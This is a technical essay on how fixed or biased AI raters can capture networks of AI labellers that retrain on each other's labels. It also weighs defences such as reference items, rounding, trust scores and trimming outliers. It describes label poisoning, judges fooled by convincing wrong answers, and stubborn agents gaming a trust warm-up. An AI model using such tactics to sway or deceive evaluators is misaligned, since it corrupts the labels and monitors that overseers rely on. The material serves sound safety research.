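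Suppose a human label is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, which gives it a divergence of 0.83. With one such label for every hundred exchanges of AI labels, the evidence per exchange is only 0.008. With so little evidence and a peer weight of 0.25, the capture formula implies that fixed raters making up about 3% of a well-connected network could capture it.

Even that rate holds only if human labels for the same item keep arriving. In practice, an item might receive three labels and then no more, while the AI raters keep exchanging opinions about it. From then on, the models without a coin apply. In those models, one fixed rater eventually brings every learner to its opinion, except learners anchored to their own evidence.

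## What happens when labels become training data?

A rater that trains on labels can generalise from them to new items. Suppose a fixed rater marks long answers correct whether or not they are right. A rater that reads one of these labels in its prompt may repeat it for that answer, but a rater trained on thousands of them may learn to favour long answers in general and will then misjudge answers the fixed rater never saw.

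Training also reduces the effect of random mistakes, which largely cancel out because nothing in an item predicts them. But a rater can learn a consistent mistake as easily as it learns the truth. A fixed rater that is always wrong about one kind of item should therefore do more lasting damage than one that makes the same number of mistakes at random.

The timing also differs. Raters label a batch of items, a developer retrains them on those labels, and the retrained raters label the next batch. A mistake can affect thousands of labels before anything corrects it.

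### A simple equation for repeated retraining

The equation below is an illustration, not a model of any real training run. Let x be the learners' average opinion about one kind of item, such as the probability they give to "correct" for long answers that are in fact wrong. In each round, a share a of the training labels comes from the truth T, a share b from the learners themselves and a share c from a fixed rater F, with a + b + c = 1. If training makes the learners match the average label, then

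new x = aT + bx + cF

The opinion stops changing when the new x equals the old one. Since 1 − b = a + c, this happens at

**x = (aT + cF) / (a + c)**

The final opinion does not depend on the peers' share, b, because the learners' own labels only repeat what they already believe. That share affects only how fast the learners reach the final opinion. In the table, the fixed rater's share is always one label in a hundred.

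| Share from truth (a) | Share from peers (b) | Final weight of the truth | Rounds to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 34 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 69 |

With a = 0.05, the fixed rater supplies 1% of the labels and ends up with 17% of the influence. With no true labels, it ends up with all the influence, as in the averaging models without outside evidence, but this happens slowly. If a developer retrained its raters once a month, 69 rounds would take nearly six years, and after ten months the learners would have moved only about 10% of the way to the fixed rater's opinion.

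The result depends heavily on what the learners pass on. The equation fits learners that pass on probabilities, or that answer yes and no in proportion to them. If each learner instead gives whichever verdict it finds more likely, the fixed rater's influence never builds up. Learners that start out right have an opinion of 0.01 after one round, but they still label every such item "incorrect", so their opinion is 0.01 again after the next round. The fixed rater would have to supply more than half of all the labels to change a verdict. The influence of true labels doesn't build up either, so learners that start out wrong and receive 5% true labels per round stay wrong indefinitely.

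### Where each round starts and which data it keeps

A round of training rarely moves a model all the way to the average label. Let s be the fraction of the distance it covers:

new x = (1 − s) · starting opinion + s · (aT + bx + cF)

If each round starts from the last round's rater, the learners move more slowly but end up at the same opinion as before. The outcome is different if each round starts again from the original base model, whose opinion is B:

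x = [(1 − s)B + saT + scF] / (1 − sb)

With s = 0.8, a = 0.05 and c = 0.01, the base model has 81% of the final influence, the truth 16% and the fixed rater 3%. Without any true labels, the fixed rater has about 4%, instead of the 100% it would eventually have if training continued from the latest version. The base model plays the same role as the initial opinion in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Restarting from the base model prevents the fixed rater from gradually gaining all the influence, but also makes the base model's mistakes very hard to correct.

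Developers must also decide what to do with old data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, distinguish three policies: replacing the old data with new output, adding the new output to it, and drawing a fixed-size sample from both. They consider the third policy the most realistic, based on what the developers of Llama, GPT and Phi have published about their training data.

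Keeping old labels can greatly slow the learners' movement toward a fixed rater's opinion. Suppose the first batch of labels is entirely true, every later batch is the same size and contains no true labels, and the fixed rater supplies 1% of each later batch. If the developer discards old batches, the learners are halfway to the fixed opinion after 69 rounds. If the developer keeps every batch and trains on them all together, the learners are only about 6% of the way there after 1,000 rounds, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. This helps only while the old labels still apply, since true labels for last year's questions may not correct a mistake about this year's.

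### When a fixed rater chooses the training data

A fixed rater can influence training without writing any labels. In many systems, a model generates its own training examples and a verifier decides which ones to keep. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that a model retrained this way can end up with the verifier's beliefs.

Their theorem concerns linear regression, which predicts a number y from a list of features x by giving each feature a coefficient. The model first estimates the coefficients from real data. In every later round, it generates new examples from its current estimate plus random noise, and the verifier accepts or rejects each one. The model then makes a new estimate using only the examples accepted in that round.

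The verifier has its own idea of the right coefficients, θc, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It accepts an example if

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

where r is the verifier's tolerance and σc allows for noise. The tolerance is wide enough that the verifier considers the true coefficients possible. The theorem states that after k rounds the model's expected squared distance from the centre is at most

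ρ²ᵏ · (expected squared distance at the start) + sampling error

where ρ is a constant below 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the sampling error vanishes and the model converges to the verifier's centre. A stricter verifier gets it there sooner, but the destination is the same.

Suppose, for example, that a model is estimating a single number whose true value is 0. The verifier accepts any output from −1 to 2, which is within 1.5 of its centre at 0.5. The model's outputs scatter around its current estimate with a standard deviation of 1, and a small first sample has left that estimate at −1. The verifier rejects the half of the first outputs that fall below −1, and the accepted ones average −0.21.

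| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The estimate improves for two rounds and then gets steadily worse, although it remains better than at the start. If the verifier's centre were more than 1 away from the truth, the model would end up worse than it began. The verifier's flaw isn't obvious, because it would accept 82% of the outputs of a perfectly accurate model. But it would reject 16% for being too low and only 2% for being too high, and over many rounds that imbalance moves the model to 0.5.

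This is the case with a = 0 in the earlier equation. Without a verifier, the estimate would only drift with sampling noise. Yi and colleagues confirmed the theorem in a 60-round simulation in which the number of examples per round grew from 100 to 5,500. With a biased verifier, the model converged to the verifier's centre instead of the truth.

### Does the same happen to images and text?

In an image test, Yi and colleagues began with a generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The verifier was a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, the 10% of generated images that the verifier rated most realistic became the next round's training data.

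The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones, and a lower score means better images. After 40 rounds, the best generator reached an FID of 21.17, not far from the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. The verifier that filtered images for the best generator had also been trained on all 60,000, so its choices passed on some of what it had learned. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, which stalled early or reversed. Quality declined severely when no verifier filtered the images.

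A second measure, the negative ELBO, estimates how badly a generator accounts for real images it has not seen. In separate runs of 50 rounds, it improved until about round 10 to 15 and then worsened to about 111, compared with 92.12 for a generator trained on all the real digits. Adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images per round changed how fast the generator improved at first, but all three versions ended with similar scores. This fits the theorem, which predicts that the verifier should determine where the generator ends up, while the amount of data should affect how fast it gets there.

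The images kept looking sharper while the negative ELBO got worse, so a developer who watched only FID would have missed the decline. The cause is less certain than in the regression case. Yi and colleagues note that the verifier tended to reject kinds of digits that are harder to generate, which reduces variety. The experiment does not show a generator learning a particular falsehood from its verifier, because nobody gave the verifier a known false belief.

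In a text experiment, Yi and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, to summarise news articles from the XSUM dataset. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with the reference summaries. Scores on new articles rose and then levelled off, but stayed near their starting level without the filter. Because the filter used the reference summaries, it was about as unbiased as this measure allows. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can help a language model, but not what a biased filter would do.

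A decline of this kind may not appear in the usual training statistics. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an image classifier trained on pictures in which every example of one class had the same added patch. Its training loss, which measures how poorly it fits its training labels, fell and then leveled off, while its accuracy on pictures of that class without the patch declined. A low, steady loss in a retrained rater likewise shows only that the rater agrees with its training labels.

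A learner optimised against a judge can learn to give wrong answers that a frozen copy of that judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the frozen judge accepted 65% of one model's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards.

### Using true labels to correct the fixed rater

The simple equation assumes that training treats every label alike. A developer who knows which labels are true can do better by using those labels to measure the fixed rater's error. Suppose an AI rater prefers the brighter of two images in 70% of all pairs, and people label a random tenth of the pairs. In that sample, the AI rater again prefers the brighter image 70% of the time, but people prefer it only 60% of the time. The developer can then subtract ten percentage points from the AI rater's figure for the whole set.

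*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies this idea to training image generators on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better. The paper proves that, with a suitable correction, an AI labeller's lasting bias does not stop the model from converging to the optimum it would reach with true preferences.

The proof requires the labeller to be independent of the training sample. An outside model with frozen weights meets this condition, but a model that trains on the same preference labels does not. This makes a fixed rater easier to correct in this way than one that keeps learning from the labels it is supposed to supply. To correct a network of raters that all retrain on shared labels, the developer would have to set aside true labels that none of the raters had trained on.

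### Models that train on each other's outputs

Vu and colleagues studied several models that learn from a common pool, as happens when developers collect training text from an internet that contains many models' output. Each model has some real data of its own, and all the models share some public real data. In each round, the models add newly generated data to the pool, and each then retrains on a mixture in which a share α comes from the pool and the rest is the original real data.

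For linear regression, they derived exact formulas for the mean and variance of every model's estimate. If α is below 1 and the real data together cover what the models need to learn, every model's average estimate converges to the truth under some further conditions. If α equals 1, the variance grows in every round and the models never settle. This matches the simple equation without a fixed rater, where any positive share of truth is enough for the average to converge to the truth.

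But the peers' share can also help in a way the simple equation misses, because each model's own data may lack something that another's contains. One rater might have seen reliable labels only for physics answers, and another only for mathematics answers. Labels from the pool then give each rater knowledge it lacked, and can make a biased estimate unbiased. In calculations for four models, Vu and colleagues found that small to moderate values of α made all of them more accurate than training on real data alone, especially when the models' own data differed most.

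They also trained three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model, for 15 rounds. One began with science questions from a dataset called SciQ, another with school mathematics, and the third with school science questions. Each round used 12,500 examples. When half of these came from the pool, the models improved at each other's subjects. For instance, the first model's loss on mathematics fell from about 3 to about 2, which was already the mathematics model's loss.

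The three models also became alike. That is good when they converge on the truth, but it makes their agreement less informative, because raters trained on the same pool are likely to share its mistakes. A fairly diverse panel could be worth fewer independent votes after retraining, even if each member became more accurate.

None of these three models was fixed. If one had kept publishing a falsehood while half of the training data came from the pool, it would have supplied a sixth of each learner's data. By the simple equation, the truth would then have had 75% of the influence. With 95% of the data from the pool and only 5% real, that share would have been 14%.

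### Can better labels for one model harm another?

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two models that retrain on real data mixed with their own and each other's outputs, including some outputs that people selected because they preferred them. The two models converge to a stable point if the share of real data is above a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the synthetic data changes the final alignment score, which measures how well the outputs match people's preferences, by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share.

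That guarantee doesn't cover cases below the threshold, where the simple equation suggests the danger is. Suppose a fixed rater supplies 10% of the labels that are not true. Its final influence is 2.4% if 80% of all labels are true, 9% if 50% are, and 66% if only 5% are.

Zhang and colleagues also show that more human selection can worsen alignment. When a model trains alone, selecting outputs people like moves it towards what they like. With two models, the selection changes the first model, whose outputs change the second, whose outputs then feed back into the first. Any of these steps can turn the change in an unhelpful direction. In a simulation with 24 parameters per model, increasing the selection for one model raised the other's alignment score when the two were weakly linked and lowered it when they were strongly linked.

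They also give a small worked example in which selection lowers the score of the model it is meant to improve. The example is less convincing than the simulation because, with the numbers it uses, repeated retraining would not reach the stable point. Part of the remaining distance to that point grows by a factor of 1.64 in each round. The simulation still shows that correcting one rater with human labels does not guarantee an improvement in the raters that learn from it.

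### Clients that send false labels

Researchers have studied false labels in shared training for some years in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a common model without sharing their private data. In the standard method, each client trains on its own data and sends its model's parameters to a server, which averages them. In an alternative based on distillation (training one model on another's predictions), clients send only their predicted labels for a public set of unlabelled items. The server trains a model on the average of these predictions and sends it to every client.

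Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, compared how distillation and parameter averaging perform when some clients send false information. They used 20 clients, ten communication rounds and an image-recognition task with ten classes. In the distillation runs, the clients sending false information all gave the same randomly chosen label for each image. In the parameter-averaging runs, they sent random noise instead of their parameters.

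Parameter averaging collapsed when 10% of the clients were false. With predicted labels, accuracy fell only slightly even at 45%. Roux and colleagues explain the difference by how much a client can send. A parameter can be any number, so one client can move the average anywhere it likes. A predicted label is a set of probabilities that sum to 1, and with a false share α the average prediction is

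α · (average false prediction) + (1 − α) · (average honest prediction)

They prove that the resulting error in each training step is at most proportional to α.

This looks encouraging for networks of AI raters, which also influence each other through labels, although two features of the experiment favoured the honest clients. Every honest client kept training on private data with true labels, so outside evidence was plentiful in every round. The false labels were also random, so the server's model had no consistent mistake to learn. A rater that always misjudged one kind of item would send labels with a consistent mistake. Roux and colleagues also designed false predictions that did considerably more damage than random ones.

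Later work studies related problems. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) examines how to combine answers from clients whose models are already trained when some are corrupted, a problem it says has received little attention. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies false labels in decentralised learning, which has no central server. As its title states, the protection a weighted average gives does not depend on the shape of the network. In the theory of fixed agents, by contrast, an agent's position in the network can matter a great deal.

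### Agreement as a reward

If true labels are scarce, developers may train on answers that several models agree on. *LLMs as a Jury* tested this on 6,000 school mathematics problems. A model wrote eight solutions to each problem, then trained on up to two that reached the target answer. The target was the true answer, the answer that three other models agreed on, or the most common answer among the model's own eight solutions.

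The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems that played no part in training.

| Source of the target answer | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | +5.5 | +10.5 |
| Agreement among three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| The model's own most common answer | +1.5 | +9.0 |

Training on the answers the other models agreed on produced about 80% of the gain from training on true answers, for both the larger and the smaller model. The larger model gained just as much from the majority vote of its own answers, so the other models' independence gave it no measurable benefit. The smaller model made more consistent mistakes, and the other models seem to have prevented it from learning them.

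Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. On the school problems that supplied the training data, the larger model gained 5.7 points with agreement as the training target and 1.7 with true answers. True answers should not be a worse target than agreement, so the gap suggests that chance or details of the method can shift a result by several points. In another test, a larger model that was already good at these problems gained nothing from any of the three targets.

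The experiment also had no feedback loop, since only one model trained, and only once. The other three never changed, so in that sense they were fixed raters, though mostly accurate ones. The experiment shows that a learner can do well with labels from fixed raters when those labels are usually right and the wrong ones rarely match each other, which is more often true of numerical answers than of pass-or-fail labels.

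### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to put raters with a fixed false opinion into a network of AI raters that retrain on each other's labels. Existing studies each include part of this setup.

| Study | Who learns | Whose output they train on | Fixed members | True data after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | One model | Its own | One verifier | None |
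| Vu and colleagues | Three language models | All three models' | None | The original data, reused |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two models | Both models' | None | Some in every round |
| Roux and colleagues | A server and at least 11 honest clients | All clients' predicted labels | Up to nine false clients | Honest clients' private data |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | One model | Its own, filtered | Three other models | None |

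Roux and colleagues come closest to this setup because their false clients belong to a group that learns from predicted labels. But those clients send random labels instead of labels that reflect a fixed opinion, and the learners are image classifiers with plenty of true labels.

Two papers cover other parts of the problem. *Convergence Theory of Knowledge Distillation in Asynchronous P2P Gossip Learning Network* (2026) examines whether disagreement shrinks among peers that exchange predictions with their neighbours and retrain at different times, without a central server. Each peer has private data, and the peers can be different kinds of model. This is close to a network of retrained raters, but the paper studies convergence among learners, not resistance to a fixed opinion. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) varies the proportion of true data in repeated training, with and without keeping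 earlier data, and its tests include a small language model. The models train on their own past output, so there is no network.

The missing experiment would not be expensive. A researcher could fine-tune ten copies of a small open model as raters, teach one to mark long wrong answers as correct, and then freeze it. In each round, each rater would label an equal share of a new batch, true labels would be added to make up 5% of the training data, and the other nine raters would retrain on the combined labels.

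The simple equation gives different predictions for three versions of this experiment. If the learners pass on probabilities and each round continues from the last, they should end up 66% of the way to the fixed rater's opinion and cover half of that distance within five rounds. If each round starts from an accurate base model and training covers 80% of the distance to the average label, they should move only 24% of the way. If the learners pass on yes-or-no verdicts, starting from the right ones, the fixed rater should change none of them. Real raters generalise in ways the equation leaves out, so the results might match none of these figures. But the predictions are far enough apart that even a small experiment could show which is closest.

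## Can fixed raters be made harmless, or useful?

If every fixed agent in the coin model holds the true opinion, the learners are certain to settle on the truth. Horstman and colleagues prove this for networks of allies, for any peer weight, number of fixed agents or arrangement of links between agents. But learners can't tell from a rater's steadiness whether it is right. Most remedies therefore limit the influence of every rater that might be fixed, which also limits what the learners can gain from each other.

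### When the fixed agents are right

Suppose the learners are almost certain of the truth, and each has only a small belief p left in the falsehood. By the same reasoning as for the capture condition, the average change in log p per toss is

−KL + log(1 − μλp)

Both terms are negative, because the tosses and the fixed agents now push in the same direction, so belief in the falsehood always shrinks.

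Horstman and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 100 agents, one of them fixed on the coin's true bias of 0.6. The learners agreed after about ten tosses and settled on that value soon afterwards, at peer weights of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.49.

These learners would find the truth without help, and a truthful fixed agent speeds them up noticeably only when evidence is weak. In a complete network of 100 agents with μ = 0.25, the formula implies that the learners need about 24 tosses to reduce a small belief in 0.3 to a hundredth of its size, with or without one truthful fixed agent. For a small belief in 0.55, the fixed agent reduces the number of tosses needed from about 900 to 600.

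Adding a truthful fixed agent to a network that already has false ones prevents the false agents from capturing the learners. But the learners then waver forever, as they do whenever fixed agents disagree.

Language models may respond less strongly to fixed raters. In Dhayalkar's simulated groups, a fixed tenth of the agents moved the average opinion by at most 0.15. If a truthful tenth had the same effect on a group whose average belief in a false claim was 0.73, the average would fall to 0.58, and the group would still lean towards the claim.

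A developer who wants to appoint a truthful fixed rater also has to identify one. The learners' agreement with a rater is poor evidence that it is right, so the developer needs some items with known answers.

### Reference items

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used such items to help companies that monitor a product with an AI judge find out why its scores have fallen. Either the product has got worse or the judge has changed, perhaps because its supplier updated the model without notice. Li set aside 200 reference items with fixed human scores. At every fifth new item, the current judge also scores a randomly chosen reference item. Changes in the product can't affect these scores, so a change in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

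The test for a change works like a series of bets. Each bet starts with a stake of 1. To bet that the judge has become stricter, the test multiplies the stake after each reference item by

1 + λ · (starting gap − current gap)

The starting gap is the judge's average gap before monitoring began, and both gaps are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. A second bet, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

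If the judge has not changed, the expected multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair and has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying its stake by 100. There are ten bets, one for each direction on each of the five scoring criteria, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Li simulated streams of 1,200 human-rated items, either assistant answers or summaries, and changed the judge after the first 300. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, which moved average scores by no more than about 0.07. The test raised an alarm in all 60 runs with answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries, typically about 500 items after the change. When the judge stayed the same, it raised a false alarm in two of 60 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation, a common alternative, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams of answers.

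The number of reference items matters a great deal. With only 50, placed at every twentieth position, the test detected the new model in four of 60 runs. In another experiment with these settings, Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, and the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The better-equipped version cost about 64% as much as running the expensive judge on every new item, and the reference items accounted for roughly a third of that cost.

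For a network with fixed raters, the test's main limitation is that it compares a judge with its own past, so a rater that has always made the same mistake never triggers the alarm. The size of the starting gap between its scores and the human scores can still reveal the mistake, but only if people and the judge use the scale in the same way. Li's test did not require this, because the starting gap already includes any constant difference.

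Small changes are also slow to detect. If the gap varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.2, then even with the best λ, the test would need about 40 reference scores to detect a shift of 0.15 and about 900 to detect one of 0.02.

A fixed set of reference answers is safer than a fixed rater because a mistake in one answer affects only that item, while a fixed rater can repeat its mistake on every new item of the same kind. The reference answers are also used only to measure the learners, which never average their opinions with them. If a developer scored every rater on the same reference items after each round of retraining, a growing gap between the learners' answers and the reference answers could reveal that the learners were moving towards a falsehood, even if they agreed perfectly with each other. The developer would have to keep those items out of the training data.

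### Listening less or checking more

The capture condition suggests lowering the peer weight or adding outside evidence between exchanges of opinion. The figures in the table, calculated from the formula, show how much of either change would protect a complete network of 100 agents when ten are fixed on the same falsehood and the truth is 0.6.

| Fixed opinion | Peer weight that prevents capture, with one toss per exchange | Tosses per exchange that prevent capture, at μ = 0.25 |
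|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Any the model allows | 1 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.55 | Below 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.59 | Below 0.002 | 124 |

Both remedies work well against large errors but poorly against small ones. To protect the learners from a bloc that is wrong by 0.01, a developer would have to make the learners give almost no weight to each other's ratings, or give them over a hundred new pieces of evidence per exchange. Both remedies make lapses rarer, but neither stops the wavering.

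Lowering the peer weight has no downside in the coin model, but it can make AI raters less able to correct their initial errors. In the Friedkin–Johnsen formula that Abedini and colleagues use, halving the weight on neighbours from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces a stubborn agent's effect on a complete group of six from 44% to 12%. It also means that a learner that starts out wrong keeps at least 60% of its first belief, instead of at least 20%, however good its peers' answers are.

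Abedini and colleagues also tried to make their learners more resistant by telling them to be more stubborn and more persuasive. These instructions generally reduced the damage, and persuasiveness helped most consistently. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, remained highly vulnerable under all the instructions they tried.

Adding evidence avoids this drawback, but human labels cost money, and more evidence does not correct a misreading that all the learners share.

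### Rounding opinions

*Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to protect repeated averaging from fixed agents, a single one of which normally converts everyone. Each learner's opinion must be a multiple of 1/m. Learners average their neighbours' opinions and round the result to the nearest multiple, so a pull too small to move an opinion to the next multiple has no effect.

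For example, on a large flat grid where every agent has eight neighbours, all the learners start with the opinion 0.6, one fixed agent holds 0, and opinions are rounded to the nearest 0.1. A learner next to the fixed agent has seven neighbours at 0.6 and one at 0. These average 0.525, so the learner moves to 0.5. Learners one step further out have at most three neighbours at 0.5, so their average is at least 0.5625, which rounds back to 0.6. Only the eight learners next to the fixed agent ever change their opinion.

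Amir and colleagues prove a general result for learners who each start with one noisy observation of the truth. For any desired accuracy, there is a step size small enough that most learners in a large enough network end up that close to the truth with high probability, even if a limited number of agents behave in any way they like. Smaller steps make the learners more accurate but also let each fixed agent's influence spread further.

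Rounding is unusual because it works best against small errors. In a complete network of 100 agents, with the learners at 0.6 and opinions rounded to steps of 0.1, agents fixed on 0.5 would move the learners only if they made up more than half of the network. But ten agents fixed on 0 would move the learners to 0.5 and then to 0.4, where they would stop. Rounding also removes small errors in how agents read each other's opinions. Akbar and colleagues found that listeners read 0.35 as 0.24 from Claude's remarks, a distortion that would disappear if agents exchanged opinions only in steps of a quarter.

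Rounding removes small corrections as well as small errors. If all the learners were slightly wrong and one neighbour was right, that neighbour's influence would vanish too. The theorem also requires that the number of agents within a given distance grow fairly slowly with that distance. Amir and colleagues note that it does not cover small-world networks, in which a few links connect any two members. Panels in which every rater sees every other, or in which one judge trains many others, are similarly compact, so they have no general guarantee of protection, and it must be checked with arithmetic like that above.

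### Trust based on past accuracy

A developer with some known answers can also reduce the influence of raters that get them wrong. Abedini and colleagues tested this in their discussion groups. In the warm-up version, each agent first answered ten questions, and its trust score was the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right received 0.64. In the sparse version, all agents started at 0.5, and the system updated their scores on a random fifth of the main questions. In both versions, the system showed listeners each speaker's score beside its message, with instructions to give more weight to speakers with higher scores.

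The table shows the share of agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In the last two columns, the stubborn agent answered the warm-up questions correctly to gain trust.

| Model | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, exploited | Warm-up and sparse, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
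| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against a stubborn agent that did not try to gain trust, the warm-up reduced the average damage from 22% to 7%. Sparse updates also helped every model except MiniMax. But when the stubborn agent exploited the warm-up, the average rose to 73%, because the system now directed the learners to believe it. Adding sparse updates brought the average down to 22%, the same as with no defence. Abedini and colleagues call this combination an effective countermeasure, which is true compared with the warm-up alone.

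An AI rater can benefit in this way without being deceptive. Suppose a fixed rater is right about everything except one kind of answer, which makes up 5% of items. It has a 60% chance of getting all ten warm-up questions right, and would then receive more trust than an honest rater that is right 80% of the time, so its errors would do more damage than before. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge the related danger of an attacker that targets only decisions the warm-up does not cover. Separate trust scores for each kind of item would help, but the developer would have to identify the right kinds in advance and have known answers for each.

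### Discarding extreme reports

Learners can limit a fixed rater's influence without known answers by ignoring the most extreme opinions they receive. *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Su and Vaidya, 2016) presents such a rule for networks in which up to f agents may misbehave in any way, including coordinating their lies and telling different lies to different neighbours. The learners know f but not which agents are dishonest.

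For every pair of possible answers, each learner keeps the log odds of one against the other. In each round it takes these steps:

1. It sorts its neighbours' reported log odds and discards the f highest and the f lowest.
2. It averages the remaining reports with its own previous value.
3. It adds the log odds from all its own observations so far.

Suppose a learner's own value is 1.0, its neighbours report 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 and −50, and f is 1. The learner discards 1.2 and −50 and averages the rest with its own value, which gives 0.95. If it discarded nothing, the average would be −7.5. The learner keeps a dishonest report only if it lies between honest ones, where it can do little harm.

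Su and Vaidya prove that all the honest learners become certain of the truth under two conditions. The first is that when the dishonest agents are removed, along with any choice of up to f other incoming links per learner, the remaining network always has exactly one group whose members can all reach each other but hear from nobody outside it. The second is that the members of this group together have enough evidence to rule out every false answer.

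In a complete network, the connection requirement means having more than 3f agents in total. A network of ten raters could therefore tolerate three fixed ones, but each learner would discard six of the nine reports it received. A star network cannot tolerate any, because each outer member has only one link. This rules out having one judge supply the labels for many others.

The rule also makes the learners overconfident. Each learner adds its whole record of observations again in every round, so its log odds grow roughly with the square of the number of rounds, while its evidence grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. The learners eventually identify the right answer, but their beliefs are too extreme to be read as probabilities.

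A slightly wrong fixed rater is harder to filter out at first, because its opinion may lie well within the range of honest opinions. In a complete network, though, the learners discard its report once they agree with each other, because even a small deviation is then the most extreme. Without further evidence, they stay at an opinion within the range of their initial ones instead of gradually moving to the fixed rater's.

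This protection depends on choosing f correctly. Suppose two of ten raters are fixed on the same opinion and f is 1. In each round, the learners discard one of the two fixed raters' reports and keep the other, which moves them an eighth of the remaining distance to the fixed opinion. Without outside evidence, they would be 74% of the way there after ten rounds. Raters built on the same model may well share a fixed opinion, so a developer who counts them as one possible fault could easily set f too low.

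Discarding extremes can also make learners ignore a lone rater who is right. Suppose nine raters read a program and call it correct, while the tenth has run it and seen it fail. The others discard the tenth rater's report because it is the most extreme. Su and Vaidya's second condition rules out this case. In a complete network, it requires at least f + 1 honest raters to have evidence against each false answer, so that the learners cannot discard all of them.

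AI panels may often fail to meet that requirement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority was wrong on about 14% of questions that at least one model had answered correctly. A developer could get a human label for an item with a lone dissenting report instead of deleting the report. This costs more than filtering and can't catch mistakes that all the raters share, but when the dissenting report is right, the human label can correct the other raters.
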